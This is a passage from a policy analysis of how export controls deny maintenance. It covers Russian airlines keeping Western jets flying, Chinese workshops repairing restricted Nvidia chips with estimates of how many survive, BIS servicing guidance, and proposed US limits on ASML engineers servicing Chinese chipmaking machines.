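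Other totals vary much more widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reports that The New York Times found $14.4 million of American-made parts in eight months of 2022, a few of them shipped directly from the United States. Kharon, a sanctions research company, found that Russian airlines had imported almost $14 billion of goods in the year after the invasion, but that total covers goods of all kinds, so it is a poor measure of the trade in spare parts.

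Prosecutors have caught only a little of this trade. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of three people linked to an Ohio company on charges of exporting $2 million of parts, less than 0.2% of what Reuters had traced. Aeroflot has also sent Airbus jets to Tehran for maintenance, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* (2026).

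Smuggling works well for small parts such as valves and displays, but it is less useful for engine overhauls, which require the maker's tools, data and approved replacement parts. Overhauls are often done in foreign workshops that have signed agreements with the maker.

### Stripping some aircraft to fly others

An airline short of spare parts can keep many more aircraft flying by cannibalising some of them. Suppose an airline has ten twin-engine jets and eight engines fail, each on a different jet. Only two jets can still fly. If mechanics put the 12 working engines on six jets, those six can fly, and the other four can supply landing gear and electronics.

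Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) estimated that cannibalisation, the removal of parts from one aircraft to repair another, had probably involved 25–30% of the Russian fleet, but said that precise data did not exist. That share may include aircraft that received parts as well as those that lost them, so it does not mean that airlines had scrapped a quarter of their jets.

Cannibalisation works best when different parts fail on different aircraft. If the same part wears out across the whole fleet at about the same time, the idle jets can't supply a working replacement. S7, Russia's largest private airline, had this problem with its newest Airbus jets.

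### Why the newest jets stopped first

The A320neo and the longer A321neo are recent Airbus models with more efficient engines. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company found a defect in the metal of some engine parts that required early removals and inspections. The defect affected airlines worldwide, but those outside Russia could send their engines for repair. Meduza (2024) reports that Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 neo jets by mid-November 2024. S7 owned or leased 31 of those 34, and its neo jets were only three to seven years old.

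S7 tried to save its remaining engine life for the busy season. Two of Kommersant's sources said engines on more than 20 of S7's jets had already reached the end of their service lives. Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions work* (2024) reports that airlines had asked the Russian government for permission to send engines abroad but had received no answer. In 2025 an Egyptian and a Philippine airline offered to operate the grounded jets, according to The Moscow Times' *Foreign Airlines Offer to Operate Grounded Airbus Jets for Russia* (2025).

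The following figures for summer 2026 come from Meduza and from Topky's *Ruské nebo zíva prázdnotou*, which both draw on Kommersant's count.

| Airline and aircraft | Idle |
|---|---|
| Pobeda, Boeing 737 | 0 of 42 |
| S7, Airbus neo jets | 32, of about 39 in 2024 |
| Ural Airlines, Airbus A321neo | 8 of 8 |
| Nordwind, Boeing 777 | 3 of 4 |
| Nordwind, Airbus A330 | 3 of 5 |

The Pratt & Whitney defect cannot explain all the groundings of new aircraft, because Ural's jets use a different engine, the Leap. The Leap had seemed slightly less of a problem in 2024.

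Older single-aisle jets have done much better. Russian workshops can overhaul the CFM56, the engine on many older A320s and on the Boeing 737-800. ATO.ru's *Russian & CIS Commercial Aviation Insights* reports that a second major Russian provider had completed its first CFM56 overhauls by January 2026. Airlines can also take parts from the many old aircraft that exist. RFE/RL reports that Russian airlines were preparing Boeing 747s to return to service because parts are plentiful, and that Iran still flies a 747 that is nearly 50 years old.

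Age is only part of the explanation, since Nordwind's 777s and A330s are not new designs. An airline with four 777s has few aircraft to strip for parts and little reason to build its own workshop for such large engines. Owners depend most on the maker when a machine needs a complex part that local workshops cannot repair and few other owners can spare. Newer aircraft also rely more on the maker's software updates.

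Russia has not managed to replace the Western jets. It planned to build 127 new aircraft between 2023 and 2025, but airlines had received only 13 by January 2026. In October 2026 Russia asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) points out that these would be Boeing or Airbus jets, so the Vietnamese airlines could face secondary sanctions.

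### What the incident counts measure

The most widely quoted safety figures do not control for the number of flights. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that foreign-built aircraft accounted for about 60% of incidents and accidents in the first eight months of 2023, and that their share had never exceeded 40% before. The share could have risen because foreign aircraft failed more often or because Russian ones failed less often.

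The share also says little about which aircraft are safer. If foreign-built aircraft still handled 95% of traffic, the number of incidents for each percentage point of traffic would be

60 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.63 for foreign-built aircraft

and

40 ÷ 5 = 8 for Russian-built ones.

The real gap per flight is probably narrower, because Russian-built aircraft tend to be smaller and fly shorter routes. The foreign jets could also have become more dangerous and still be safer than the Russian-built ones.

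Novaya Gazeta Europe and Aviaincident, an online channel that collects incident reports, later estimated, more worryingly, that 2025 might have up to four times as many incidents as 2024. Passenger numbers fell that year, so extra flying is unlikely to explain the rise. Fuller reporting could explain some of it, and such counts can mix minor faults with serious ones. A similar channel listed five engine problems in about a week of March 2026, but one was on a Russian-built Superjet and another was an oil-system warning.

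Inspection results are stronger evidence of poor maintenance. Verkkouutiset reports that Russian inspectors grounded more than 480 aircraft between 2023 and 2025, about half the passenger fleet, for breaking safety rules. They found falsified maintenance and repairs by unauthorised organisations, and the head of the inspectorate called the problem systemic. These figures have no earlier baseline, and inspectors may have looked harder after 2022. The figures also show that Russian officials did stop some unsafe aircraft from flying. In June 2026 Rosaviatsia grounded three of Azur Air's nine jets after inspecting the insides of their engines with a camera, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026).

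### The argument over passenger safety

Russia has taken its objections to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. In October 2023 it filed a complaint against 37 states under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which lets ICAO's Council decide disputes between members. Russia probably wanted to use the case to win concessions on sanctions, according to *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, a legal analysis.

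Russia tried again at ICAO's assembly in September 2025. The Russian Federation's *Incompatibility of Unilateral Coercive Measures with the Provisions of the Convention* (2025) argues that bans on parts, maintenance, insurance and overflight endanger flight safety and violate freedom of movement. It adds that Iran, Belarus, Venezuela and North Korea have faced similar restrictions. Iran has long made the same safety argument against American sanctions.

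That month, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question* (2025) said that Russian civil aviation "continues to develop dynamically", which weakened the government's own claim that passengers are in danger. ch-aviation reports that the assembly ended on 3 October without supporting Russia's request and that Russia failed to regain its seat on the Council.

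The sanctioning states reply that Russia created much of the danger. In 2022 ICAO called on Russia to stop registering aircraft that were still on another country's register, because dual registration made it unclear who was responsible for their safety. The European Commission welcomed that decision and accused Russia of breaking safety rules to get round sanctions, according to Travel Tomorrow.

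This reply is only partly convincing. An airline that cannot get a part can ground the aircraft, and Russian airlines often have. But the states that imposed the ban could expect some airlines to fly anyway. A passenger in Siberia may have no other practical way to travel and no way to check the engine.

Western governments could reduce the risk to passengers by letting aircraft makers send safety warnings and repair advice but no parts, much as BIS let American companies tell Huawei about security flaws. However, this would also help the airlines keep earning money from the jets.

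The United States has given fuller relief to Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, which BIS put under a denial order in 2022. Kikot (2025) reports in *Russia seeks lifting of aviation sanctions over flight safety concerns* that Washington lifted its sanctions on the airline in September 2025. Belavia carried 8.4% more passengers that year, but most of the year had passed before the relief came.

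Sanctions relief now lets Belavia repair its aircraft more safely, but it could also open a supply route to Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia lobbies UN aviation agency to end air sanctions* describes renewed scrutiny of transfers through Belarus. A supplier can record the serial number of landing gear it sends to Minsk, but someone would have to inspect Belavia's aircraft and stores to find out whether the airline still had it.

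## Keeping restricted Nvidia chips running without the maker's support

Owners of restricted Nvidia chips in China have much the same problem as Russian airlines, because American export rules forbid Nvidia to repair or replace the chips. A small repair trade does some of this work. At the failure rate Meta recorded on 16,384 H100s, about 75% of chips would still work after three years without repairs, or about 95% if repairers could fix four failures in five.

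Chinese developers who rent chips abroad do not depend on this trade. *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), an AFP report in the Korea Times, mentions a White House adviser's claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. A Thai data centre that bought its chips lawfully can normally use Nvidia's warranty, unlike the owner of a smuggled server in Shenzhen, who has to find a local repairer.

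### The repair trade in Shenzhen

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report reprinted by BNN Bloomberg, describes about a dozen small companies offering to repair AI chips, mostly H100s and their predecessor, the A100. The United States barred both from China in September 2022. By then the A100 had been on sale for more than two years, so some of the A100s being repaired may have entered China lawfully.

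One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. It tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. Another Shenzhen firm switched from renting out chips to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price. The work includes software testing, fan repairs, and finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory.

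The two firms' repair prices are consistent with each other. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server at around $190,000, or less than $24,000 a chip, and 10% of that is at most $2,400. Replacing the chip costs far more, as H100s were selling for $45,000 to $53,000 on China's black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. Rented out at $2 an hour, a repaired H100 would earn back even a $2,800 repair in 58 days.

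Nearly all the details about the trade come from people Reuters did not name. The two repairers supplied the number of firms, the monthly totals and the prices, and they had a commercial reason to sound busy. "Up to 500" is a maximum, and the description of the test room comes from the firm's own advertising. Reuters does not report how many repairs succeed or how long they last, which would matter more than the number of chips the workshops handle.

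TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* estimated tens of thousands of repairs a year by multiplying the larger firm's maximum by a dozen firms. Reuters made no such estimate, and the second firm's capacity is less than half the larger firm's. Together the two could repair at most 8,400 chips a year. But if 9% of chips failed annually, that would be enough to attempt a repair on every failure in a stock of about 93,000 chips, so even a fairly small repair trade could make a difference.

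Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its authorised partners could provide the necessary service. It called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because American lawmakers are more likely to demand tracking if smuggled chips seem useful. If the repairs last, their prices contradict the economic claim.

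Reports from 2026 cover sales more than repairs. In November, eTeknix's *Nvidia B300 Servers Banned in China Are Being Sold Openly* described a seller in a Shenzhen market offering a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for about $3 million, five to six times the American price. Sellers said their regular customers included Russians and Iranians. Owners who pay that much have a strong reason to repair a failed chip, but the offer doesn't show that anyone in Shenzhen can repair a B300.

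### How often the chips fail

The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the training run. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. With 16,384 H100s in the cluster, the yearly rate is

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.

Meta's table lists the 148 faults as 30.1% of the total of 419, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The percentage is probably the misprint, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95%.

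A fault can interrupt training without destroying the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) covers 855 days of operation of 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois. Resetting the chip or restarting the server cleared many of the serious errors. One server was out of use for 23 hours but needed no new part. One bad chip can also interrupt a run several times. The 9% is therefore better read as a high estimate of the share of H100s a well-run data centre would lose each year.

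Meta's later data give a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 chips. Faulty chips and high-bandwidth memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions they list. Assuming eight chips to a server, the yearly rate is

(2.3 ÷ 1,000) × (365 ÷ 8) × (205 ÷ 678) ≈ 3%.

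Some of the 122 faults listed under "PCIe device" also involved the chips, and counting all of them would raise the rate to about 5%. Part of Meta's improvement came from aggressively removing malfunctioning chips. An operator who cannot buy replacements would be more likely to leave a suspect chip in place.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a newer chip, the B200, in a South Korean-run cluster of 504. It reports 13 hardware failures involving the chips over 55 days in late 2025, equivalent to 17% a year. But it describes replacing only one chip, equivalent to about 1% a year. The cluster is so small that a few more or fewer failures would change either figure a lot.

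Chips in older machines failed much faster. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the 18,688 Nvidia chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average, which would mean about 30% failing each year if the failure rate were steady.

| Chips | What the figure counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18,688 in Titan (*GATE*) | Failed chips | about 30% |
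| 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Interruptions from faulty chips or their memory | 9% |
| About 32,000 at Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | Interruptions from faulty chips or their memory | 3% |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | Hardware failures involving the chips | 17% |
| The same 504 B200s (Lablup) | The one replacement it describes | about 1% |

People in the Chinese chip trade told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If the repair rate is constant, 39% of chips need repair within a year when the average is two years, and 18% when it is five. These rates are far above Meta's, perhaps because some of the chips had run around the clock for years. The estimates also come from people who see many broken chips, and a chip can count as needing repair just because a fan has worn out.

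### How many of 10,000 chips would survive

Let N₀ be the number of chips at the start, f the share that fails each year and r the share of failures that somebody repairs. After t years the number still working is

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f × (1 − r))ᵗ.

With f at 9% and no repairs, the operator of the 10,000 H100s would have

10,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 7,536 chips

after three years. If his technicians repaired 80% of the failures, he would have

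10,000 × 0.982³ ≈ 9,470 chips.

Repairs would therefore save about 1,930 chips, which would earn about $34 million a year at $2 an hour each. Other failure rates give very different results.

| Yearly failure rate | Surviving three years, no repairs | Half of failures repaired | 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 9% | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| 17% | 57% | 77% | 90% |
| 30% | 34% | 61% | 83% |

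At a failure rate of 3% a year, the operator could almost ignore maintenance denial for three years, but at 30% he would lose two-thirds of his chips in that time without repairs. A government that wants to know how fast denial would work therefore needs better data on permanent failures of the restricted chips, including old ones, because most published figures come from new clusters that still had the maker's support.

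The model wrongly treats every chip as equally likely to fail. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. If a few bad chips fail early, losses should slow once they are gone, though wear can raise the rate again later. A single value of f is good enough for comparing policies over three years, but not for estimating losses in the tenth year.

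### Swapping chips and keeping spares

Even a modest failure rate spoils many servers, because each holds eight chips. If 9% of the chips fail at random in a year, the chance that all eight in a server still work is

0.91⁸ ≈ 47%.

Only about 588 of the operator's 1,250 servers would still have all eight chips working. By moving working chips between servers, as Russian airlines move engines between jets, technicians could fill about 1,137. Lablup's cluster shows that it is possible to replace a single chip in such a server. The operator would need people who could swap chips without damaging them, but no new parts from Nvidia.

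Spares can hide the losses for a while. To keep all 10,000 places filled for t years, the operator would need roughly

S = N₀ × f × (1 − r) × t

spare chips. With f at 9%, three years would take 2,700 spares without repairs and 540 with 80% of failures repaired. Operators normally keep far fewer. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a 480-chip training run, mentions four for 60. At the lower of these ratios the operator would have 500 spare chips, which would last less than seven months without repairs and nearly three years with them.

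New purchases would also make up for losses. A site that loses 900 chips a year can stay at full size by smuggling in 900, or 180 if it repairs 80% of its failures. Some chips are supplied lawfully. In August 2026 Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s, a slightly newer chip than the H100, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. Each shipment equals about eleven years of unrepaired losses at the operator's site, though the companies may use these chips only in Hong Kong.

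Chinese companies are also looking for substitutes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* cites a report that they have ordered more than 10 million RTX Pro 5500s, a desktop chip that complies with the export rules. In early tests, large numbers of these chips could train small AI models. The chips cannot replace an H100 inside an existing server, but a company that owns both could move its lighter work to them and keep the H100s for large training runs.

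### Wearing out and falling behind

A Chinese developer with H100s also faces competitors elsewhere who can buy newer chips. Nvidia claims that its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the later Blackwell generation, trains large models four times as fast as the same number of H100s. It also claims that the rack runs finished models 30 times as fast, under conditions Nvidia chose.

If the training figure is right, 10,000 working H100s do the work of 2,500 of the newer chips. After three years with no repairs, the surviving H100s would do the work of about 1,880, and a competitor with 10,000 newer chips would have 5.3 times the developer's computing power. With 80% of failures repaired, the H100s would do the work of about 2,370, and the ratio would be 4.2. Most of the gap comes from the developer's lack of new chips.

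The real gap may be smaller. Patel and Nishball calculated that the newer chips cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run, so four times the speed provides only about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar. They also reported in August 2025 that nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 racks, partly because the racks were unreliable.

Wear matters relatively more to the hospital group, which can manage with old chips as long as they work. Nearly all the harm to this group would come from the missing repairs. Export controls on new chips already hold back a developer that wants to keep up, and maintenance denial adds little to that effect.

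### Memory, switches and cooling

Faults in an H100's high-bandwidth memory are much harder to repair than a broken fan or circuit board. The memory consists of stacks of thin chips inside the same package as the processor, so a repairer cannot unsolder and replace a stack as they could the separate memory chips on a gaming card.

The chip can repair some memory faults by replacing a failed row of memory cells with a spare. Lablup explains that after eight permanent faults in one bank of memory, the chip reports that it can no longer do this and needs replacing. Another chip in the same cluster used 254 spare rows for faults it could correct, most of them within a few weeks. It never raised an alarm, but the server eventually stopped detecting it, and the operators replaced it.

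Memory therefore limits how high r can go. Suppose that repairers can fix 80% of other faults but no memory faults. With the Llama 3 counts, the share repaired falls to

0.8 × 148 ÷ 220 ≈ 54%,

and 88% of the chips survive three years, down from 95%. This is a pessimistic assumption, since some memory errors do no lasting damage.

Memory errors may be a growing problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that they occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100, and memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe. Cui and colleagues found memory over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip, but their main results cover the A100 and the A40, which is from the same generation.

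In newer racks, one failed part can also affect more chips. A GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, has 72 AI chips in 18 trays and nine trays of switches that connect them. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), each switch tray holds two switch chips, and every AI chip has one link to each of the 18 switch chips. A failed switch chip therefore affects all 72 AI chips, although each should lose only about 6% of its connections. The same kind of fault in an eight-chip server would affect eight chips.

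Patel and Nishball reported in 2025 that the copper wiring behind the trays was also unreliable, even after long testing, and that the tools for finding faults were poor. Their publication, SemiAnalysis, later noted that Nvidia had worked hard to fix the wiring. Customers in good standing benefit from that work, but an operator who bought an early rack and then lost Nvidia's support might have to find the faults himself.

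Nvidia's choice of circuit board makes repairs harder still. According to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, the GB300 uses a design that rules out replacing individual AI chips. Each board carries two of them and a general-purpose processor. If a failure of either chip means discarding the board, and 9% of chips fail each year, the share of boards that survive three years without repairs is

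0.91⁶ ≈ 57%,

compared with 75% for chips that technicians can replace one at a time. Owners could keep a damaged board in use if its other chip still worked, so the actual loss might be smaller.

Liquid cooling adds work that ordinary computer technicians have not done before. Lenovo's version of the rack cools the processors and switches with liquid and the other parts with air. RDP, an Indian supplier, says technicians can remove a tray without draining the system, but need special training and must check for leaks afterwards. It warns that waiting for a spare tray to clear customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. RDP has a commercial interest in stressing this, but the delay is plausible, and a sanctioned operator might wait much longer.

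Pumps, hoses and couplings are easier to copy than a memory stack. Cooling faults caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later data, though Meta had trained staff and spare parts, and its servers may have used mostly air cooling. Cooling is probably a smaller long-term problem than memory or switches for an operator under maintenance denial, but a leak he cannot repair could stop 72 chips within hours.

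Smugglers and their customers seem to prefer eight-chip servers to large racks because the servers are easier to move and hide, according to a report cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of the elaborate smuggling operations the report described. If the report is right, Chinese repairers can keep working mainly on the kind of server they already know, and the companies most at risk of losing support for a rack are operators abroad who bought theirs openly.

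### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Many of those operators learned from BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that some of their chips might have reached them unlawfully. The guidance confirmed that companies need a licence to send advanced chips to a business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the business itself is elsewhere.

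BIS presented this as a restatement of its 2023 rule and said the requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. Exporters could reasonably have doubted this, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations and BIS had then decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, add that the Government Accountability Office, a US government watchdog, added to exporters' uncertainty about which requirements applied. On 12 May, it found that BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS had sent it to Congress. The finding could not force BIS to enforce anything.

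The move also made the requirement stricter. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew who the chips were for. The requirement now applies whether or not the exporter knew. A server maker could therefore break the rule by shipping to a Singaporean company whose Chinese parent it didn't know about.

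Yet BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise follow the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing installed chips. Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that these activities would not violate General Prohibition 10.

Without that sentence, the guidance could have caused trouble within days. BIS had just told every data centre that unlicensed shipments to Chinese subsidiaries were violations, and an operator who knew this could not lawfully have run, repaired or even thrown away chips shipped that way.

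BIS gave no reason for the exemption. One likely reason is fairness, since some companies may have bought chips in good faith after BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS may also have wanted to avoid cutting off other customers in the same buildings. And if BIS had banned all use of the chips, some owners might have sold them to smugglers, who would put them where neither BIS nor Nvidia could see them. Opponents can argue that the exemption lets Chinese companies keep computing power they should never have received. This objection is strongest when the buyer knew about the 2023 rule and used a subsidiary to get around it.

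### Whom the servicing exemption protects

The exemption helps an independent data-centre company that hosts such chips and did not try to evade the rules. The hospital group would benefit if it rented from such a company, because repairs to the shared power supply and network could continue.

Its effect on the Chinese subsidiaries is less certain. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". A broad reading could include a subsidiary that runs its own data centre and honestly misunderstood the law, while a narrower one would exclude any company that should have applied for a licence.

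Repair firms also have reason to be careful. The sentence refers to operators, and a Korean contractor that services their cooling plant is not an operator. The contractor is probably safe, because it would make little sense to let operators continue servicing but forbid everyone they hire to do it. Its lawyers may still want BIS to confirm this in writing.

The exemption also covers less than a warranty. Reuters' sources said Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under warranty where it can lawfully help. But the guidance requires a licence to send a new chip to a Chinese-owned subsidiary, with a few exceptions, even when servicing the old one is permitted. In the model, the exemption lets the subsidiary raise r by repairing failed chips but provides no spares, so skill at repairing chips is valuable outside China as well.

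The Shenzhen repairers get no protection from it, because they do not run data centres and the chips they repair include H100s, which nobody could legally send to China without a licence. Their daily work may violate General Prohibition 10, but it is legal in China, and a small firm with no American business has little reason to fear BIS. BIS could put such a firm on the Entity List, which might cut it off from American test equipment but not from the broken chips it strips for parts.

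The exemption lasts only "until further notice", which gives an operator little certainty when planning three years of repairs, and the November 2026 rule has since added a licensing deadline for those who serve Chinese companies on a large scale. But if BIS ended the exemption and stopped repairs at a Chinese subsidiary with 10,000 H100s, the subsidiary would lose little computing at first. With 9% of chips failing each year, about 9,100 would still work after a year, compared with 9,820 if the subsidiary could still repair 80% of its failures.

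## Servicing of chipmaking machines in China

A Chinese company that cannot repair or replace its Nvidia chips can buy Huawei's instead, if Chinese factories can make enough of them. Those factories print their most advanced chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers still service them. The United States has restricted such work by its own citizens and companies since October 2022, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring a US licence for ASML's engineers too. If the engineers left, Chinese output of advanced chips would probably start to suffer within one to two years, though the published estimates are weak.

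### Why the machines need their makers

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer to print one layer of a chip's circuits, and repeats this for dozens of layers. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese plants use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most capable of these, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

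To make an AI chip on such a machine, a plant has to expose some layers several times with different patterns. The exposures must line up to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A machine that drifts slightly out of calibration can therefore spoil AI chips while still printing good chips for washing machines.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, keep full-time staff at their customers' plants who calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and swap parts. They regularly replace the laser that produces a DUV machine's light. This laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The market research firm TrendForce adds that the machines run on proprietary software and settings that an outside repairer may struggle to replace.

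### How soon output would suffer

ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think that all the machines would be inoperable within a year, but does not itself expect Chinese plants to stop. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months before yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) fall, but cites no source. Falling yields are a much smaller problem than inoperable machines, so the two estimates differ more than their timeframes suggest.

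ASML's former and current chief executives have said little that would settle the matter. Christophe Fouquet, the current chief executive, said in September 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make 7-, 5- and possibly 3-nanometre-class chips, but with worsening results and at an uneconomic cost, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. He was describing plants that still had ASML's support.

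Such plants already waste many chips. Industry insiders put the yield on advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A plant's output of good chips depends on both its yield and the share of the time its machines are running. If poor maintenance cut running time from 90% to 75% and yield from 40% to 30% (illustrative figures, apart from the 40%), the plant would make

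(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 63%

as many good chips as before, although nothing had broken down for good.

China could protect its AI chips at the expense of others. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that its plants own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. Suppose that AI chips need 60 of them and that a quarter of all the machines stop working each year without ASML. After two years

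340 × 0.75² ≈ 191

would still run. A government that gave AI priority could keep the 60 going with parts from the rest, and makers of cars and household electronics would lose their chips first. This would be harder than moving engines between Russian airliners, because several companies own the machines and the AI chips need the better models.

### American engineers leave, Dutch engineers stay

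On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that, from 12 October, "US persons" would need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and the rule applies even if the parts they handle are outside the EAR. Within days the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese memory maker, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

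The withdrawal did not stop China from making advanced chips. Less than a year later, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a relatively advanced Chinese-made processor that analysts suspected was made on an ASML DUV machine (Fortune, 2024). SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, now makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor on DUV machines. But the withdrawal is a poor test of a full servicing ban, because ASML's other engineers and Tokyo Electron's kept working.

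In April 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML's servicing as well. That September the Dutch took over licensing of two immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, from the US, which had restricted them a year earlier because they contained American parts. ASML also needs Dutch licences for spare parts and software updates for these machines. The Dutch government can therefore block ASML's support for a particular plant, but it has mostly not done so. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2026) contrasts Dutch policy with the stricter American one.

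### The reported off switch

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable EUV chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China. The report is not evidence that ASML could switch off the DUV machines in Chinese plants, and a plant that feared this could disconnect its machines.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, suggested in 2022 that an invader could not run the company's plants because they depend on constant supplies of materials, parts, software and advice from abroad. If he was right, refusing service would have much the same effect as an off switch, but more slowly. Chinese plants are better placed to cope than an invader would be, because they have had years to prepare and they employ people who know the machines.

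### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would require an American licence for servicing, whatever the engineer's nationality. Its sponsors introduced it on 2 April as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Three weeks later its main sponsor, Representative Baumgartner, offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which is the best available guide to the version in the defence bill.

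| | 2 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at the listed plants | Licence required, and refused as a matter of policy | Licence required, standard for granting it unclear |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named |

The April substitute defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, testing, software and firmware updates, training, remote troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who talked a Chinese colleague through a fault by telephone would need a licence.

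The strictest controls apply to "key" plants, which are plants in China that make advanced chips, plants belonging to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and plants of SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, which the bill identifies through an earlier defence law. Tom's Hardware reported that the revised bill still named five companies, but this text omits Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The omission makes little difference to Huawei's AI chips, because any Chinese-owned plant that makes them would count as a key plant anyway. Existing foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt while their foreign owners keep them.

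The substitute requires a licence to service the most important equipment anywhere in China, so servicing immersion machines at even an ordinary Chinese-owned plant that makes chips for cars would probably require one. The effect on such plants would then depend on how readily BIS granted licences. For key plants, the substitute directs officials to confirm that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of refusal that the preceding clause sets for exports, or only that America and its allies should use one standard.

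The substitute also covers components, and lists DUV light sources, optics and lasers among those that officials must consider. It applies to foreign goods that contain any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. A Japanese laser with one such chip in its controller would be covered. ChinaTalk doubts that officials would enforce the act beyond the minimum, so Gigaphoton might still supply some customers.

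The Netherlands and Japan would have to require licences for servicing and adopt a presumption against exporting the important equipment to China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself, for example by restricting what ASML may do with American-made components. If the act became law in late December 2026 with these deadlines, the allies would have until about August 2027 to comply, or October with the extension. The act would expire after five years.

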